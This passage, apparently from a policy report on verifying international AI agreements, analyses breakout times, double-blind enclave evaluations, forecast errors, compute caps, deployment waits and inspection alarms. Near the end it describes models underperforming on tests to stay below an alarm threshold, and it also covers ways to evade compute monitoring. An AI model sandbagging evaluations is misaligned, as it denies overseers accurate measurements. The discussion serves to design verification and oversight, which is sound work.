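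A party can also gain from a rival's closed models through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does so much worse on cyber exploits than on general tests. If so, a distilled model's general scores could overstate what it contributes to research, whereas the usual error is to understate it.

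Theft can suddenly shorten a party's breakout time. Suppose a party's methods are a tenth as efficient as its rival's, and it faces a 1,000-fold gap while the rival faces a 100-fold one. At the sixfold rate, its breakout would take 46 months. If it stole the rival's methods the day after an inspection, breakout would take only 31 months, and the inspectors' estimate would be 15 months too long. Stealing the rival's model weights would also give it the rival's research automation. Every estimate of a weaker party's breakout time therefore depends on how well the stronger parties guard their own models.

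### Evidence that helps a rival

Loss curves, experiment records and the dates of internal models give the best evidence of how fast a developer is moving, but they can also show a rival which methods work. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence for that reason, even though METR is not a competitor. In a treaty inspection, the report would go to a rival. If that rival learned one method that doubled training efficiency, its own breakout time would shorten by nearly 5 months in the basic formula.

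Inspectors have to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Harack and colleagues describe this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

### Tests on secured hardware

One remedy is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a computer that keeps its memory encrypted even against whoever owns it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a version that hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer:

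1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches software they have approved.
4. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
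5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

If one side wants to hide part of its code, a program can check that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. A 2024 trial had used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

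Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes bring newer chips almost to normal speed. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

The pilot still required trust that rival states would not have. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the signatures. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against a user. In the pilot these were Google, Nvidia and Intel, all American companies. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to risk its best model by trusting them to act independently of the US government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About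 AI Development* adds that Nvidia did not design its secure mode to resist advanced physical attacks, which a state with the machine in its own building could attempt.

Tests of research automation would also be much harder to run this way. The pilot ran fixed prompts through a small model on a single H100, whereas METR's NanoGPT agents each had 32 H100s and spent hours writing and running code. An enclave for that work would have to cover many chips and let the agent use its tools freely without leaking anything. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to larger clusters, and CAISI's *Announcement* describes an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations.

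*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building devices into AI hardware that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. This would make it harder to present an old model as the latest one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in under two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

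### Neutral inspectors and pass-or-fail reports

Without secure hardware, an agreement could rely on a neutral data center that both sides have checked, or on neutral inspectors, who might live at the site and have only limited contact with their home countries. Inspections could start sooner than the technical schemes, and they let testers retrain a model or follow up a strange result. But a few foreigners would learn a developer's most valuable methods. To avoid that, the two states could jointly build an AI system that runs the evaluation and reports only the conclusion, if they could agree that neither had tampered with it.

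Any of these arrangements could report only part of what it measures. The least revealing option is a pass or fail result, such as whether a model speeds up algorithmic progress more than twofold. This discloses almost nothing about methods, but it also leaves out most of the information needed to predict breakout. In the 100-fold example, speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.9 would both pass, with breakout times of 28 and 16 months. Repeated tests with different pass marks could reveal the actual speed-up, since seven tests with well-chosen pass marks are enough to identify one value among 128. The parties would therefore have to agree on the pass marks and the number of tests in advance.

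Reporting a range would be a better compromise:

| Reported speed-up in methods | Breakout time for a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 times | More than 21 months |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 15 to 21 months |
| 2 to 3 times | 10 to 15 months |
| Above 3 times | Less than 10 months |

A rival would learn little from such a report that it could use in its own laboratory. But the rival would have to accept the result without seeing the evidence, so it could trust the ranges only as much as it trusted the people or machines that produced them.

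## Forecast errors and the limits an agreement can set

Every breakout time is a forecast that depends on how capable a party's models are and how much those models speed up its research. Forecasters have been predicting both since early 2025, and we can now check some of their predictions against what happened. The parties to an agreement would need limits that still work if their own forecasts are as wrong as these were.

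### Predictions of what models can do

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted in February 2025 how AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. The researchers used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They expected the best agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project, so this forecast was slightly too high. Some of the researchers had thought their forecasts were too low, because most of their data came from models without reasoning training.

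They were much less certain about RE-Bench, the closest of the three to AI research. They estimated that AI would reach expert-level performance on it in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans nearly eight years, so negotiators could not base a 12-month margin on it.

Epoch AI checked a separate survey of forecasters and found that the median prediction for 2025 was basically right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. One likely reason is that respondents expected companies to be reluctant to report high hacking scores. They had to guess both what models could do and what companies would disclose, as would a state that relied on a rival's published results.

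The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

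These are all errors in forecasting capability, and those in *AI 2027* would change the breakout time only moderately. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, a 10-month breakout would take about 15 months. But nobody can correct for such errors in advance without knowing their direction.

### Predictions of the effect on research

Errors about how much AI speeds up research have been harder to identify. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the actual speed-up was behind this forecast, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when it was writing the scenario. The group later explained that METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down.

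Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall capability progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. On the earlier assumptions, that corresponds to a speed-up in methods by a factor of about 2.4.

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's range is clearly below METR's main estimate for Anthropic, but it may be about right for the industry. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution was about 1.3-fold, near the top of his range.

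Greenblatt had earlier considered a much faster scenario. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes earlier arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by that summer. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The faster scenario overestimated capability, and the low forecast for 2026 probably underestimated AI's effect on research. Slow capability progress in one year did not mean that AI would contribute little to research the following year.

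Some apparent errors come from comparing different quantities. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* warns that a fivefold speed-up in labour does not necessarily make research five times as fast. A forecaster could therefore be right about labour but seem badly wrong if the forecast is compared with a measurement of overall capability.

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute provides the most direct evidence on how people infer research speed from AI capability. Eight AI experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

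The participants then considered several hypothetical test results. Supposing that AI systems beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18% and the experts' to only 20.5%. Neither group thought that superhuman scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative. So even people who agreed about a model's capability would not have assumed that a threefold acceleration would follow.

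It is too early to judge these forecasts, because they run to 2029. METR's doubling at Anthropic also uses a later baseline. Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8%, but the sample was small, and participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

Forecasts can also change faster than a treaty could. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027.

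Nobody has tested forecasts for the later stages, which matter most for breakout. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for one vastly better than the best human, and 2,000 for superintelligence. It estimates that the last step would take 95 years at the unassisted human pace, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. At 250 times that pace, the central estimate falls to under five months, with an interval from a few days to 4,000 years.

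### From growing to capped compute

The largest gap in the evidence is that every observed acceleration comes from companies with a growing supply of chips. A breakout forecast concerns a state that spends years under a cap and then stops complying, and nobody has observed either stage.

Better methods account for about half of AI scaling since 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. But researchers found those methods while their experiment compute was growing, so the record cannot show how many they would have found without that growth.

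The difference could make breakout slower than today's data suggest. Suppose AI triples a company's research labour while its experiment compute doubles. If the Cobb-Douglas formula gives the two inputs equal weight, methods improve 2.4 times as fast. If compute did not grow, they would improve only 1.7 times as fast. In the example with a 100-fold gap and sixfold yearly gains, an inspector who assumed the 2.4-fold speedup would predict breakout in 13 months, but without compute growth it would take 18.

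A party's record under a cap could mislead inspectors in the opposite direction. Suppose a party normally spends 66% of its chips on research, the agreement allows 15%, and its models would double the pace at which its methods improve if it still spent 66%. Under the cap, its methods would improve at only 95% of the old pace. Inspectors who extrapolated from that would predict that breakout would take 32 months. But if the party broke out, it could return its chips to research and finish in about 15 months.

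It might go even faster if it had saved up ideas it had not tried at scale, as OpenAI may have done before its loss fell sharply in 2026.

Inspectors should therefore not take slow progress under a cap as evidence of a long breakout time. They need to know what the party's models could do with more chips. A developer could help them find out by choosing some research teams at random, capping their chips for six months, and then lifting the cap. This would show how research adapts to a cap and how quickly it rebounds afterwards.

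### What the error does to a decision

The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real country. It uses the 2.6-year baseline from the same example and assumes the other parties need 12 months to detect a breakout and respond. The speed-ups apply to methods.

| Speed-up in methods | Breakout time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 3 months |
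| 3 times | 10 months | None; the response comes 2 months late |

The agreement is safe at the middle estimate of the speed-up but not at the high one. Averaging the breakout times would hide this risk. If the three rows had chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average breakout time would be 16 months, well above 12, but the agreement would still have a one-in-four chance of failing. The parties should therefore set limits using a speed-up near the top of the plausible range.

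Errors in the estimated gap or in the normal rate of efficiency growth can matter just as much. If the gap were 30-fold instead of 100-fold, breakout at a twofold speed-up would take 11 months, and the margin would disappear. If efficiency normally tripled each year instead of growing sixfold, breakout would take 17 months even at a threefold speed-up.

Better access would narrow the range but probably not eliminate it. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Shortening the response may be easier. If the parties agreed in advance how they would respond, and cut the total from 12 months to nine, the agreement would hold in all three rows.

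### Two parties with equal chips

Suppose two parties have the same number of chips and the same 100-fold gap, but party B has better models for research than party A. The last two columns show the effect of a 1.5-fold error in either direction.

| Party | Measured speed-up in methods | Breakout time | If the true speed-up is lower | If it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 times | 24 months | 31 months | 16 months |
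| B | 3 times | 10 months | 15 months | 7 months |

In the lower estimate for A, AI does not speed up A's research at all. B has at least 16 months to notice and stop a breakout by A, while A may have only seven months to stop one by B. An equal cap would therefore protect only B, and A would have good reason to reject it.

A might ask B to accept fewer chips. If this only shrank B's largest training run, B would have to give up 90% of its chips to raise its breakout time from 10 months to 15. If it also slowed B's experiments, and labour and compute had equal weights, giving up about 44% would be enough. The size of the cut the parties would negotiate therefore depends mostly on an unresolved question about compute bottlenecks.

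### A target for breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, before that month's summit between the United States and China, would apply the reasoning of the Iran deal directly. It would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, including AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can carry out attacks with biological weapons.

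The author sets a long target to allow for forecast error. He or she wants a true breakout time of at least a year, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. Under the basic formula, a two-year target still leaves 12 months if the true speed-up is twice the estimate, and a three-year target still leaves 12 months if the true speed-up is three times the estimate.

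Reaching the target would require tight restrictions. In the example, restricting a party to models that speed up its methods only 1.3-fold would give a two-year breakout time. Restricting models could not by itself give three years, because the party would need only 31 months even without any help from AI. To reach three years, the party would also have to give up about half of its chips.

The proposal lets parties trade model capability for chips. According to the proposal, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. In the example, that exchange is fair only if GPT-6 speeds up methods 1.2 to 1.7 times as much as Fable 5.0, depending on how much chips matter for experiments. Tests on research tasks might be accurate enough to tell whether the ratio is in that range.

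The limits would also change with events. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order parties to destroy their strongest permitted model. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, the authority could reduce the number of chips each party may hold. This would keep the agreement from becoming outdated, but a party with little to lose could abuse it by leaking a method to make its rival destroy a better model.

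Destroying a model would also be hard to confirm, because a hidden copy fits on ordinary storage. Even a party that complied could train the model again after a breakout if it still had the methods, though this might take 10,000 H100s most of a year. Destruction would add that delay only if no copy survived.

A target for each party would handle unequal parties better than an equal cap, since a party with stronger models would get fewer chips. But it would give every party a reason to make its models look weak. A partial solution, used in the Iran deal, is to calculate the limits from breakout time but leave breakout time out of the text. The agreement would then list numbers of chips and named models, with dates for recalculating the limits.

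### Limits on compute for research

The proposal by Dean and Larsen would limit the share of its chips that a company uses to make AI more capable. It works in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips and models it used, and which AI agents launched further jobs.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability research and other uses.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
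4. An outside auditor checks the results.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and that this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Under this design, each disclosure includes an error estimate. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect under robust auditing means 6% of all the company's compute, a party that reports using the permitted 15% for research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. This error would matter less than a threefold error in the research speed-up.

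The most likely ways to cheat are to use chips that are not in the company's records or to describe capability research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful work as capability research, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. They also treat activities that use little computation as negligible. That makes sense for slowing progress today, but a party preparing to break out could collect ideas with little computation and test them later.

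A percentage limit does not make parties equal. A company with ten times as many chips as another could use ten times as much research compute under the same 15% rule, and it might also have better models. The rule also leaves the chips in place, so a party that went from 15% back to 66% would have 4.4 times as much compute for research on the first day. But if the chips were monitored, the change could appear in the next disclosure, so this kind of breakout would be quick to detect.

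Other limits on research need the same records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. For example, a rule against using a new model for research is hard to enforce unless inspectors know what all the chips are being used for.

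### Waiting periods before a model does research

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where it can be verified. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

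In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a speed limit to a list of principles for US legislation. A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

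| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland also estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if the most dangerous models were six Claude generations away, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

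The wait is weak protection against breakout because the new model already exists, and a party that stops complying can use it immediately. The wait would mainly help by giving inspectors time to test the model before it speeds up anyone's research. A 90-day wait is slightly longer than the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

A party could also dispute when the wait begins. The AI Futures Project notes that companies now update their models so often that "finishes training" is a misnomer. A developer might make many small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the rule. Lifland's estimates make the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement.

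The wait sets back a leading party more than one whose models contribute little to its research, so it narrows the gap between them somewhat. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse methods to steal. The United States would then lose less of its lead by acting first, but China could still catch up.

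A longer delay could work alongside a limit on research compute. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find the limit about as good as the delay or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limit slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

### Alarms that trigger an inspection

An alarm is a measurement that entitles the other parties to inspect but does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Because a false alarm leads only to an inspection, the parties can set the alarm well below the dangerous level. They need that margin because Anthropic's experience with a threshold of 2 showed that a measurement can lie on either side of the threshold for months.

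In the running example, breakout takes 12 months when methods improve about 2.6 times as fast. Suppose 95% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true speed-up. The table compares three alarm settings, again as an illustration.

| Alarm set at | Chance of missing a party at 2.6 | Chance of a false alarm for a party at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 50% | under 1% |
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
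| 1.75 times | 3% | 23% |

An alarm set at the dangerous level would miss half of the parties that had just reached it. An alarm set at 2 would miss one in ten of them but would cause some unnecessary inspections. Testing more often would help only if the errors differed from test to test, so it would not correct a wrong assumption about compute bottlenecks that all the tests shared.

When the parties are unequal, the alarm should depend on estimated breakout time rather than on the speed-up alone. A party with few chips and a wide gap could then have strong models without triggering the alarm, while a party with many chips would trigger it sooner.

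The parties would also need to test often. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts coding speed-ups by assuming that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up in methods grew the same way, with the part above 1 doubling every six months, it would rise from 1.5 to 2 to 3 within a year, and breakout time would fall from 21 months to 10. With tests every six months and an assessment as long as METR's, up to eight and a half months could pass before anyone knew that the speed-up had risen. That could leave only three and a half of the 12 months for the response.

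A party that knows the threshold for an alarm could make its models underperform on tests to stay just below it. Combining different kinds of evidence would make this harder. The parties could agree to inspect after a sudden rise in research compute, a new model that scores far above the trend, or a large difference between a model's test results and the amount of work its developer gives it. They could also carry out some inspections at random, so that a low score would never rule out an inspection.

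Rivals might use alarms as a pretext for learning each other's methods, so each party would probably want a yearly limit on inspections and a neutral team to conduct them. Refusal to allow an inspection is the harder problem, because a party that is already breaking out gains from every week of argument about access. If the agreement treated a refusal as a violation after a fixed number of days, the other parties could start to respond without first proving what was being hidden.
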